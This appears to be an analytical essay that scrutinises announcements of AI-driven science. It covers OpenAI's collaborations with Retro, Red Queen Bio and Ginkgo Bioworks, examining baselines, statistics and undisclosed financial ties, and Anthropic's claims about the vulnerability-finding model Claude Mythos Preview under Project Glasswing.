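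The statement about the research team is also narrower than it first appears. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2025 that the project began when Retro approached OpenAI, according to an extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Created an AI Model For Longevity Science*. Both accounts can be true if Retro made the approach and OpenAI's researchers agreed to it. The researchers would still have known, or could easily have found out, that their chief executive was Retro's main backer. OpenAI did not say whether Altman stayed out of decisions about the project, who approved the staff time and computing power, or who owns the new proteins.

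OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that no money had changed hands, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI has created an AI model for longevity science* (2025), which reprinted part of the magazine's article. This rules out a payment for a good result, but it also means that Retro received a custom AI model, and the labour of the people who built it, without paying. In return, OpenAI could have its protein designs tested in Retro's laboratory, which was useful because computer tests give little indication of whether a designed protein will work in a cell. A board would normally want someone other than Altman to judge whether the exchange was fair to OpenAI.

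Altman's personal finances make this more important. He has no equity in OpenAI, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports his explanation. Unlike a chief executive who owns shares in his company, he would lose no money if OpenAI gave away something valuable, but he would gain if the gift made Retro more valuable. If his stake were still worth the $180 million he paid, a 10% rise in Retro's value would be worth $18 million to him.

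Retro also stood to benefit from good publicity. MIT Technology Review suggested that the association with Altman and OpenAI could help the company hire staff and raise money. Retro's chief executive, Joe Betts-Lacroix, did not answer when asked if it was fundraising. A week after the press first reported the result, Fortune (2025) reported that Retro was talking to venture capitalists and sovereign wealth funds about new investment, with a target of $1 billion.

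None of this is evidence that anyone altered a measurement. The stake is more likely to have affected which results were published. If the redesigned proteins had failed, OpenAI's researchers would have had to decide whether to announce a disappointing result about a company their chief executive had funded. Many companies would quietly drop such a project even without a personal tie, so the chance of hearing about a failure was probably already low, and the tie made it lower.

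### How 2.6 and 36 became 79

The Red Queen Bio result concerns molecular cloning, a routine way of copying a piece of DNA. Researchers join the piece to a small ring of DNA called a plasmid, get bacteria to take up the ring, and let them multiply into colonies. Much of the DNA is wasted during joining and uptake. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) counts the correct clones, confirmed by DNA sequencing, that researchers recovered from a fixed amount of starting DNA. The baseline was a standard procedure using a commercial kit.

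GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, proposed changes to the procedure, and human scientists carried them out. For the joining step, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 new reactions in each of five rounds, 44 in all, and received the best data from each round before proposing the next. For the uptake step, it proposed 13 procedures in a single round, and the researchers chose the best one.

In the joining step, GPT-5's best idea was to add two proteins, RecA and gp32, which improved the yield 2.6-fold. Gp32 untangles the loose ends of the DNA, and RecA helps each end pair with its match. For the uptake step, the best idea was to spin the bacteria down in a centrifuge, remove half of the liquid and resuspend them in the rest before adding the DNA, which improved the yield 36-fold. The two changes together improved it 79-fold.

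OpenAI called the combined improvement "additive", but the measured 79-fold gain is much closer to the product of the two separate gains (2.6 times 36, or about 94) than to their sum (about 39). Once the bacteria were concentrated, the new proteins multiplied the yield by about 2.2. Counted in doublings, the 2.6-fold gain from the proteins is about 1.4 and the 36-fold gain from the centrifuge step is about 5.2, so the centrifuge step supplied nearly four-fifths of the improvement.

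OpenAI wrote in its opening summary that over multiple rounds GPT-5 "introduced a novel mechanism that improved cloning efficiency by 79x", but that mechanism, the pairing of RecA with gp32, gave a 2.6-fold improvement. Most of the gain came from the centrifuge step, which took one round and was, in OpenAI's words, "unexpectedly simple". OpenAI considered this step new too, but acknowledged that other researchers had reported a similar approach that concentrated the cells at an earlier stage.

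OpenAI printed the separate figures, so a reader who continues past the summary can work all this out. It also printed facts that made its result look smaller. Earlier researchers had improved similar reactions about 2.5-fold with a different protein, so GPT-5's new mechanism was about as good as the best known addition. OpenAI did not expect the new method to compete with the standard one for most purposes, because the standard one is simpler and more robust. It listed earlier work that came close to combining RecA and gp32, including a patent. In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, Miles Wang of OpenAI said the result was "not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology".

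OpenAI also disclosed that its early measurements were noisy. The researchers first measured each proposal only once, so the top result could have been partly luck. If all 44 reactions had been no better than the baseline, and each measurement had a typical error of 30%, the best of them would on average have looked about 65% better. When the researchers retested the top eight reactions, many showed smaller effects. OpenAI also described a "jackpot" pattern in one family of reactions, in which a single strong outlier could carry the whole family into later rounds.

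The surviving candidate, a fifth-round reaction, matched its original performance when retested. The final figures of 2.6, 36 and 79 come from three further experiments, so a lucky first measurement did not inflate them. Removing either protein made the reaction worse than the baseline, which is good evidence that the two work together. Because OpenAI published the number of proposals, the failures on retest and the repeated measurements, readers can correct for selection, which Farina and colleagues' receivers could not fully do. However, there were only three further experiments, and the same team ran them.

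The 36-fold gain deserves the most scrutiny. Removing half of the liquid only doubles the concentration of bacteria, so a gain of more than 30-fold must involve something else. OpenAI suggested that each cell was exposed to more DNA and that having less buffer made the heat treatment, which prompts the bacteria to take up DNA, more abrupt. Both explanations are plausible, but it is also plausible that the baseline was unusually poor in this laboratory on those days, which would inflate the multiple in the same way as the missing markers in the Retro experiment.

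OpenAI's test of a laboratory robot shows how a fold improvement can obscure a low yield. The robot and human researchers each ran the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's early improvements to it. The improvement was 2.39-fold for the humans and 2.13-fold for the robot, which OpenAI described as 89% of human performance. OpenAI also reported that the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as the humans, which is the comparison a working biologist would care about.

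OpenAI presented the experiment as a measure of how well GPT-5 can improve laboratory work, but the baseline was an unmodified kit rather than a human scientist's attempt. A good molecular biologist limited to the same 44 reactions and 13 uptake procedures might have found a 5-fold gain or a 100-fold one, but nobody tested this. The Retro project did a little better on this point, since its pilot screen included SOX2 variants that Retro's scientists had designed by hand.

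### OpenAI's stake in Red Queen Bio

Red Queen Bio develops defences against biological threats that AI might help to create. Its founders, Nikolai Eroshenko and Hannu Rajaniemi, spun it out of their earlier company, HelixNano, in 2025. On 13 November 2025, OpenAI announced that it would lead the start-up's $15 million seed round (The Star, *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*, 2025). The laboratory result followed on 16 December. Six days later, the law firm Goodwin (2025) issued a press release about its work on the financing, with OpenAI's name in the title.

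The investment was therefore public knowledge before the result came out. But OpenAI's announcement of the result described Red Queen Bio only as "a biosecurity start-up" and did not mention the investment. OpenAI listed Eroshenko first among the authors, again without mentioning it. Axios, to which OpenAI had given the story first, also left it out. Axios quoted Eroshenko, then Red Queen Bio's chief scientist, as saying that he had been unsure at the start whether GPT-5 would discover anything new and now saw "some glimpses of creativity". Readers probably took this for the view of an outside biologist whom the model had won over, and would have read it differently if they had known that OpenAI was his company's lead investor.

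OpenAI's investment probably did not buy the result. When Rajaniemi launched Red Queen Bio in November, he wrote that HelixNano had already worked with OpenAI and had seen its models invent new laboratory methods, which the partners would soon publish. The early results may have helped persuade OpenAI to invest. Still, OpenAI had led the start-up's first funding round by the time the two companies presented their findings publicly, and a young company has good reasons not to embarrass its lead investor.

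OpenAI's financial interest in Red Queen Bio's success is tiny. The whole seed round was $15 million, when a deal with Microsoft valued OpenAI at $500 billion. The announcement stood to benefit OpenAI mainly as evidence that its models can do useful biology. Axios noted that AI had made slower progress in biology than in mathematics or physics.

Red Queen Bio would have had an interest in an impressive result even without OpenAI's money. Its business depends on the belief that AI is becoming good enough at biology to be dangerous, and a model that invents laboratory methods supports that belief. The belief may well be correct, and it is reasonable for people convinced of a threat to sell defences against it. But disclosing the investment would not have revealed this second interest, which readers would have had to infer from the company's purpose. By September 2026 Red Queen Bio had raised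 $36 million, with Eroshenko as chief executive, and was planning its first clinical trials for 2027, according to *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026).

### The better disclosure came with the weaker evidence

The Retro announcement discloses at the end that Altman is an investor, but the Red Queen Bio announcement does not disclose OpenAI's stake. Adding "in which OpenAI is the lead investor" at the first mention of the company would have disclosed it. On every other point, the Red Queen Bio announcement is more informative.

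Red Queen Bio's measure is closer than Retro's to what a user of the method wants. Cloning is meant to produce sequence-verified clones, so getting more of them from the same DNA is a useful gain. Stem-cell markers are a sign that reprogramming is under way, but a patient or a drug company would care about how many usable stem cells it produces. Both headlines gave multiples without the absolute numbers behind them. OpenAI chose a more practical measure for its experiment with Ginkgo Bioworks, which compared the cost of a product with a published figure.

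Neither announcement reports a test by anyone outside the partnership, but other laboratories could repeat much of the Red Queen Bio work. The kit, plasmid and bacteria are all commercial products, OpenAI described the centrifuge step in enough detail to try, and one round of experiments takes a day or two. OpenAI left out some details of the new enzyme reaction, such as how much RecA and gp32 to add, but the centrifuge step accounts for most of the gain. Thousands of laboratories would also have their own reason to test that step, because an inexpensive way to get 30 times as many colonies would be useful to them.

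An outside test of the Retro result would take longer and would need the sequences. OpenAI labelled four of the best combinations RK1 to RK4. At 317 letters for each version of SOX2 and 513 for each version of KLF4, the sequences for all four would come to about 3,300 letters, or roughly a page of text.

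## Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI: a 40% cost cut against a published figure

Seven weeks after the Red Queen Bio result, OpenAI announced another laboratory experiment run by GPT-5, this time with Ginkgo Bioworks, a publicly traded Boston company that builds robotic laboratories. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the two companies cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with another research group's published result.

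Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Researchers break open bacteria, keep the contents (the *extract*), and add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with chemicals such as salts, sugars, amino acids and the building blocks of RNA. The machinery in the extract then makes the protein in a tube within a day. The method is a quick way to test new protein designs, but the ingredients are expensive. Ginkgo and OpenAI tried to find a cheaper recipe for one protein, superfolder green fluorescent protein. It glows, so an instrument can measure how much of it a mixture has produced.

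### Six rounds

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe an experimental loop that ran six times in six months. GPT-5 designed experiments for plastic plates with 384 wells, enough for 78 mixtures in four copies each, plus controls. Software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 wrote notes on the results and designed the next round.

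In the first round GPT-5 had no example recipes and relied on what it had learned in training. Copies of the same mixture often differed by more than 40%, so Ginkgo's staff reformulated some of the chemical stocks, which cut the typical variation to 17%. GPT-5 also kept asking for chemicals that weren't on its list, so the staff had it rank its requests and bought those they could find.

The six rounds used 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures. In its announcement, OpenAI attributed 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures to the six rounds, but Smith and colleagues report those figures as the total for the whole project. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reported that the 36,000 tests took two months, which is how long the last three rounds took.

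The headline cost came from 2-millilitre tubes that people filled by hand, not from the robots' plates. From the fourth round on, the researchers retested promising mixtures in these tubes. The reaction needs oxygen, and tubes let in more of it than small wells do. The cheapest recipe in the tubes made 3.04 grams of protein per litre at $422 per gram.

### Splitting the 40%

The comparison figure is based on work by a group led by the bioengineer Michael Jewett. Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) released the recipe in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* as a preprint in August 2025. They aimed to reduce the cost of the added chemicals, and got it down to about $60 per gram of protein. Smith and colleagues instead measured the cost of all the ingredients, including extract and DNA. They divided $1,676 per litre, from a table in Olsen's supplement, by the yield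 of 2.4 grams per litre to get $698 per gram.

The rest of the breakdown follows from the published numbers.

| | Olsen and colleagues | GPT-5's cheapest recipe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chemicals, per litre | $143 | about $79 | −45% |
| Extract and DNA, per litre | $1,533 | about $1,204 | −21% |
| All ingredients, per litre | $1,676 | about $1,283 | −23% |
| Protein made, grams per litre | 2.4 | 3.04 | +27% |
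| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 | −40% |

The new mixture is 23% cheaper and makes 27% more protein, so the cost per gram of protein falls by about 40% (0.77 / 1.27 ≈ 0.60). That cost covers only what goes into the tube, not the robots, the staff or purifying the protein afterwards. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is not comparable with the price of a commercial kit, although they mention that one kit works out at $800,000 per gram.

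The new mixture saves about $393 per litre, $64 from the chemicals and $329 from using less extract and DNA. Olsen's recipe contains 30% extract by volume and 8.7 nanomoles of DNA per litre, while all of Ginkgo's best recipes contain 25% extract and 5 nanomoles of DNA per litre. According to the methods section, the robots put the same amount of extract and DNA into every well by default. More than four-fifths of the saving per litre therefore came from settings that people had fixed in advance, and GPT-5 varied the rest of the mixture.

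This does not make the saving trivial. Using less extract saves money only if the yield holds up, and Olsen and colleagues found their own recipe's yield quite sensitive to the amount of extract. GPT-5's recipes made more protein from less of the expensive ingredients. The $64 saved on chemicals also came with a sensible change. The cheapest recipe uses about a fifth as much of three RNA building blocks as Olsen's and replaces a fourth with guanine, which is cheaper. Olsen and colleagues had already shown that guanine and ribose could do that job.

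### The borrowed baseline

Smith and colleagues do not report testing Olsen's recipe in Ginkgo's laboratory. The 27% gain in yield compares measurements made by two groups, with different extract, equipment and people. Ginkgo also converted the glow into grams using a protein standard it had purified itself. If that standard were off by 10%, every yield Ginkgo measured would be off by about 10%, but a side-by-side test would cancel the error because it would affect both recipes equally.

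Olsen and colleagues give the best evidence of how misleading it can be to compare a new result with another laboratory's published figure. Before designing their own recipe, they prepared nine published ones in their laboratory. Three produced more protein than reported and six produced less, with yields ranging from about a quarter of the published figure to 1.6 times it. If they had compared their recipe with the published figures, it would have appeared worse than one that was reported to make 4 grams per litre but made 1 in their laboratory.

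If Olsen's recipe had made 3.04 grams per litre at Ginkgo, the same as the new one, it would have cost $551 per gram and the reported cut would have been 23%. If it had made 1.6 times its published yield, the largest increase among the nine, the cut would have been under 5%. It could equally have fallen short of its published yield, in which case the true cut would have been more than 40%.

An error that large is unlikely for this recipe. Olsen and colleagues sent it to two other universities, where different researchers prepared their own extract and chemicals, and the yields at the three sites agreed to within about 9%. If Ginkgo had got 9% more than the published yield, its saving would still have been about 34%. The main reason for doubt is that Ginkgo had improved its extract during the project, which would probably have raised the yield of the older recipe as well. The three-site test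 can't show by how much.

The choice of vessel matters at least as much. Olsen and colleagues also ran their recipe in a 4-millilitre reactor fed with pure oxygen and got 3.7 grams per litre. By Smith's method, that comes to about $453 per gram, 7% above Ginkgo's figure. "State of the art" here therefore means the best published result in one kind of tube, although comparing tubes with tubes is fairer, since extra oxygen might help the new recipe too.

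In the 384-well plates that the robots used, the cheapest recipe made 0.29 grams per litre, against roughly 0.25 for Olsen's, which Smith and colleagues estimated from a chart. Some of GPT-5's other recipes did two or three times better than Olsen's in plates, which supports OpenAI's claim that the model found mixtures suited to automated laboratories. Two of the best recipes had error ranges more than half as large as their yields.

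Luck in picking the cheapest recipe probably explains little of the result. Smith and colleagues list six top recipes, and even the most expensive, at $470 per gram, is 33% cheaper than $698.

Smith and colleagues calculated the cost of their extract and DNA using Olsen's unit prices, which they say allows a direct comparison. That is reasonable for comparing recipes, because otherwise a cheaper supplier could make a recipe look better than it is. It is less reasonable when the extract itself has changed. Ginkgo grew its bacteria in controlled fermenters and Olsen's group grew theirs in shaken flasks, so the $422 figure combines the performance of Ginkgo's extract with the price of Olsen's.

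Nobody outside Ginkgo knows whether this error overstates or understates the saving. Fermenters produce many more cells per litre, so Ginkgo's extract may well be cheaper to make. If its extract and DNA together cost 25% more than Olsen's, the new recipe would cost about $521 per gram and the saving would fall to 25%. The saving would disappear if they cost about 70% more.

Testing Olsen's recipe with Ginkgo's extract would have answered most of these questions at almost no cost. Every ingredient in the recipe also appears in at least one of Ginkgo's six best recipes, so the company had them all in stock. Smith and colleagues ran each of their own tube tests four times, so a measured baseline would have taken only four more tubes in a project that tested almost 30,000 mixtures.

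### Who earned the improvement

The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, after several things had changed at once. Ginkgo's staff had switched to a different DNA template and improved how they prepared the extract. GPT-5 had gained internet access, a computer with data-analysis software, much more detailed data from earlier plates, and Olsen's preprint, which included the benchmark recipe.

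Smith and colleagues list these changes and credit the improvement to all of them together. OpenAI was less careful in its announcement. It said that GPT-5 took three rounds to set the record once the model had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, but it left out the new extract and DNA. Among the limitations, it mentioned that people had been needed for "protocol improvements", which few readers would connect with the jump in performance.

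The change of DNA template matters less to the 40% cost cut than to the account of the model's progress. The final template is nearly identical to the one Olsen's group used, so switching to it probably removed a disadvantage. The improved extract, however, could have given Ginkgo a real advantage over the published figure.

Ginkgo could have separated the staff's contribution from the model's with one more plate, by rerunning the best mixtures from the third round with the new extract and DNA. Any gain on that plate could have been credited to the staff, and any further gain in the fourth round to the model and its new information. Smith and colleagues report no such test.

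They also report no control without the model. GPT-5's mixtures improved over six rounds, but mixtures chosen by a biochemist, or by a standard statistical program using the same data, might have improved too. Olsen and colleagues used statistical design, a machine-learning program and their own expertise, and reached their recipe after 1,231 mixtures and about 175 hours of laboratory work. The Ginkgo project tested 24 times as many mixtures, starting without Olsen's recipe and finishing with it. Researchers in other fields do run this kind of control. For example, *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compares a conventional optimisation method with an AI agent on a colour-mixing task.

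Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, has given the volume of experiments most of the credit. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a podcast interview, he said the breakthrough came because the model could run experiments, and "wasn't that it was so smart". He also said he would like to see a direct contest between AI and human scientists. Crediting the experiments serves Ginkgo's commercial interest, because the company sells the capacity to run them. OpenAI, which sells the model, gave it more credit in its own announcement.

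There is some good evidence that GPT-5 contributed ideas as well as patience. Before it had seen Olsen's preprint, it proposed replacing one expensive group of RNA building blocks with a cheaper form, a swap that was central to Olsen's low cost. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, treats this proposal as some of the strongest evidence in the study. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because several older published recipes used the cheaper form and the model could have learned of it in training. Still, proposing the right idea from the literature is part of a scientist's job. Also, only two of the 480 plates had basic design errors.

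Costs per gram kept falling in the fifth and sixth rounds, and Smith and colleagues mention no further change to how they made the extract or DNA. So the loop of model and robots was probably improving the recipe by itself at that stage, though an ordinary optimisation program might have done the same.

Jewett, whose record the companies claimed to have beaten, is the most useful outside source. Buntz reported that Jewett told Nature the new recipe was "broadly similar" to his and that it was hard to know how much his group's paper had helped GPT-5. Jewett also told Scientific American that the work was "a pretty big deal". Praise from a rival deserves more weight than praise from a partner. His two comments are compatible because the automated method impressed him more than the recipe did.

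Based on the published data, GPT-5 could account for almost any share of the 40% cut, from a small part to most of it. If it contributed only the cheaper chemicals, with the yield and the amounts of extract and DNA unchanged, the cost per gram would have fallen by about 4%. If its mixtures also raised the yield while using less extract and DNA, it accounts for most of the cut. Its true share depends mainly on how good Ginkgo's new extract was, which a side-by-side test would have shown.

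### Other proteins

The 40% applies to only one protein, green fluorescent protein, which is stable and folds readily. That makes it convenient for testing, but it may not represent the medicines and enzymes that people want to make. Smith and colleagues tried one of their six best recipes on twelve other proteins. Six of the proteins were visible on a gel, which separates proteins by size, and nine were detectable with a more sensitive method that makes a small tag on the protein light up.

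A protein can show up on a gel at a yield far too small to be worth producing, and Smith and colleagues gave no yields or costs for the twelve proteins. They tested the twelve with a recipe that cost $466 per gram of the fluorescent protein, so the $422 recipe has no reported results for any protein except the fluorescent one. They concluded that particular proteins might need further optimisation.

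Olsen and colleagues tested this more thoroughly. They made more than 20 proteins with their recipe, including 15 used in medicine, and compared it with two older recipes in the same laboratory. Counting only the cost of chemicals, every protein in the comparison was cheaper to make with the new recipe than with the standard one. This does not show that Olsen's recipe generalises better than GPT-5's, because the two were tested on different sets of proteins.

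OpenAI stated in its announcement that the result covered one protein and one cell-free system, but it did not mention the twelve other proteins. The announcement's title describes a lower cost for cell-free protein synthesis in general.

### Interests and openness

Smith and colleagues clearly disclose that all the authors are current or former employees of Ginkgo and OpenAI, which funded the work. The disclosure does not mention what Ginkgo sells. Scientific American reported that Ginkgo opened its laboratory to outside customers on 2 March 2026, less than a month after the announcement, with experiments starting at $39 a run. It also reported that the improved reaction mixture was on sale. Kelly told Sequoia Capital that Ginkgo had sold 97 robots to the United States Department of Energy and that he eventually wanted to sell chemicals suited to automated laboratories.

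The result advertised the robots, the laboratory service and the mixture. Ginkgo, a small company with a new service to launch, therefore had a much larger commercial interest in the experiment than OpenAI did. Ginkgo also had reason to want the mixture to work, because customers who buy it will find out if it doesn't.

Ginkgo and OpenAI also have an older personal tie through Sam Altman. Kelly said that Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, brought Ginkgo into it in 2014. Y Combinator was Ginkgo's first investor, according to Friedman's *Ginkgo Bioworks (S14) is going public today*. Neither the announcement nor the paper mentions this history or says whether anyone at OpenAI holds Ginkgo shares. A twelve-year-old introduction is a much weaker tie than Altman's $180 million investment in Retro, but either document could have settled the question of shares in one sentence.

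The Ginkgo experiment is far more open than the Retro one. Smith and colleagues published the exact concentration of every ingredient in their six best recipes, the DNA sequence, the methods and the software that checked GPT-5's designs. They also disclosed the failed plates and the changes that staff made. Almost every criticism above depends on numbers they published. They name the medium in which Ginkgo grew its bacteria but don't list its contents in the methods. An outside laboratory could still test a recipe with its own extract, which would show whether the recipe works outside Ginkgo.

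Publishing a recipe also makes the claim more credible, because a company that expects other laboratories to test the recipe has a reason not to exaggerate. That reason is strongest when those laboratories include the group whose record the company claims to have broken. No outside laboratory appears to have published a replication so far.

One possible place for it is Northwestern University, where Olsen did her work. In August 2026 Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced that it expected to supply five of its robotic carts and its software to a new cell-free laboratory there, which aims to establish reproducible protocols. The laboratory would depend on Ginkgo's equipment, so it would not be fully independent. But it would have a practical reason to run both recipes with the same extract, because it will have to choose one.

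## Project Glasswing: claims about a security model that could not be fully published

Ginkgo and OpenAI could publish their recipe because a cheaper way to make a glowing protein helps nobody do harm. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software. Anyone who reads the details of an unrepaired flaw, however, can use them against the people who run that software. This gave Anthropic a legitimate reason to keep most of its evidence secret, but it also had a commercial reason to want people to believe its claims.

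Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before other models caught up. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA; the network and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, after which they would pay for it. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

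### What outsiders could check in April

Anthropic's main claim was that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, and that no major operating system or web browser was free of them. Severity is a rating, from low to critical, of the damage an attacker could do by exploiting a flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical evidence, but it could describe only a few of the flaws because software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of them. Those it described included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg.

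There was little other public evidence. In April VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, searched the main public catalogue and found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 40 credited Anthropic's researchers and one was explicitly attributed to Glasswing.

The figure of "thousands" of flaws was an extrapolation. The model rated the severity of its own findings, and contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports. Their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the remaining findings, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. But the 198 reports were not a random sample, because Anthropic sent the most severe findings to reviewers first.

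Secrecy justified withholding the details of each flaw but not the totals, since an attacker learns nothing useful from the number of findings that reviewers rejected. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, pointed out that the model's 244-page system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests, contained no count of new vulnerabilities and no false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues disclosed more about their work on OpenBSD. They reported about a thousand runs, a total cost under $20,000 and several dozen findings, and warned that the $50 cost of the run that found the old flaw made sense only in hindsight. Few joint announcements give the number of attempts.

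Some readers repeated the published numbers without their conditions. In one test, Mythos Preview turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks 181 times, whereas Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Opus 4.6 had found those flaws, Firefox's developer Mozilla had already fixed them, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. Yet *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, said that Mythos had found the flaws and turned them into 181 usable attacks.

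### A fingerprint of a hidden document

Anthropic addressed part of the secrecy problem with *cryptographic commitments*. It ran each unpublished document through SHA-3, a standard function that turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Anthropic published hashes for findings in seven categories and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then run the released document through SHA-3 and check whether the result matches the published hash.

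The method also depends on Anthropic being unable to write two documents with the same hash and later release whichever looks better. For the version of SHA-3 that Anthropic used at launch, finding such a pair would take about 2^112 attempts (roughly 5 followed by 33 zeros), more than any computer could make.

If a document released later matches the published hash, Anthropic must have had that exact document by the day it published the hash, so it could not have announced the discovery before making it. Until the document is released, the hash proves nothing about its contents, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the files could be empty. Even a match doesn't show whether the flaw is severe, whether the model found it without help, or how many attempts failed.

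In May 2026 Anthropic began a public ledger of hashes. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash now covers the model's severity rating and the outside reviewer's rating, if there was one at the time. Anthropic therefore can't quietly lower the model's rating after a maintainer disagrees with it. It also never removes a hash from the ledger, so readers can see how many findings it later withdrew.

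Findings that fail before Anthropic enters them in the ledger leave no such trace. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, while the model and its relatives had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Pre-registration avoids this gap, and Anthropic could have narrowed it at launch by publishing one hash of its complete list of findings, including the model's rating for each. Once most of the flaws were fixed, anyone could have checked what "thousands" meant in April.

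The ledger's dates are also weaker evidence than they look. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or posted the hash. An outsider can confirm only that the hash was posted by the day someone independent saved a copy of the page.

### Tests by outsiders

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most careful outside test, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, within about a week of the launch. One set of tasks required the model to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other exercise was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22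 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

AISI had no product to sell and used the same exercise for every model, so its comparison is better evidence than a partner's praise. But the model succeeded in 3 of only 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI also warned that its simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Rob Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026), argued that the results on single tasks continued an existing trend across several laboratories and that the main advance was in the long simulation. He also calculated that a human expert would still do the job more cheaply and reliably.

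AISI did not check Anthropic's claim about the number of flaws, but maintainers could check it for their own software. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. He signed up for access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but the access never arrived, so somebody else scanned curl for him. He wrote in a post collected with daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, his team concluded that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

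Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing". He said that AI tools had become far better than older software at finding flaws, and that other AI tools had already led to two or three hundred fixes in curl. He acknowledged that those tools had already found the easier bugs, so a lower count for Mythos was to be expected. But by late May his team had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities for the same forthcoming release, which suggests that the Mythos scan had missed most of them. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-checked one, and a maintainer may be pleased when a famous tool finds little wrong with it.

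Mozilla repaired 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 after a scan with Mythos Preview, compared with 22 security-sensitive bugs after an earlier scan with Opus 4.6, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of them, so the gain was in speed and quantity. The 12-fold ratio would measure the improvement in the model only if both scans had covered the same code with the same effort. A news report reposted as *Mozilla* noted that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, gave no detail on how severe the 271 were. Still, Mozilla spent its engineers' time on the repairs, which it would be unlikely to do unless the flaws were real.

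In its first progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Anthropic cited AISI and Mozilla as external testers whose experience agreed with its partners'. It also cited two "academic benchmarks", ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which Mythos Preview scored highest. Anthropic disclosed much further down the page that it had supported the development of both benchmarks. The scores may be fair, but Anthropic should have disclosed its support next to them.

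### How the numbers held up

Anthropic has published running totals since May, which allow a comparison with the launch. The figures below cover Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, not the partners' work. The May repair figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in early June, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| | April | May | November |
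|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws flagged, all severities | "thousands" of high or critical | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed, mostly by outside firms | 198 | 1,752 (rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | not given | 1,587 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | not given | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | under 1% of those flagged | 97 | 629 |

Later results supported the severity ratings least. At launch in April, reviewers' ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of 198 reports. In May, reviewers agreed that 1,094 (62%) of the 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical belonged in that range, or 69% if false positives are excluded. The May test was easier to pass, since a flaw that the model called critical and the reviewer called high still counted as confirmed. The April sample may have included findings with lower ratings, so the two samples are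 not quite alike.

Maintainers were even stricter. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings in the ledger that both the model and a maintainer had assessed. The model had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may underrate flaws in their own software, but they also know which parts of it an attacker can reach.

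The claim that the model found "thousands" of severe vulnerabilities is probably true. The model had rated 6,202 findings high or critical by May, so the claim is false only if fewer than a third of them deserved the rating. Reviewers confirmed the rating for 62% of the findings they checked. Even by the maintainers' stricter standard, about 3,000 would qualify, provided that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones. Maintainers had repaired only 629 findings by November, and if their ratings apply to all of those repairs, about 320 were of high or critical severity.

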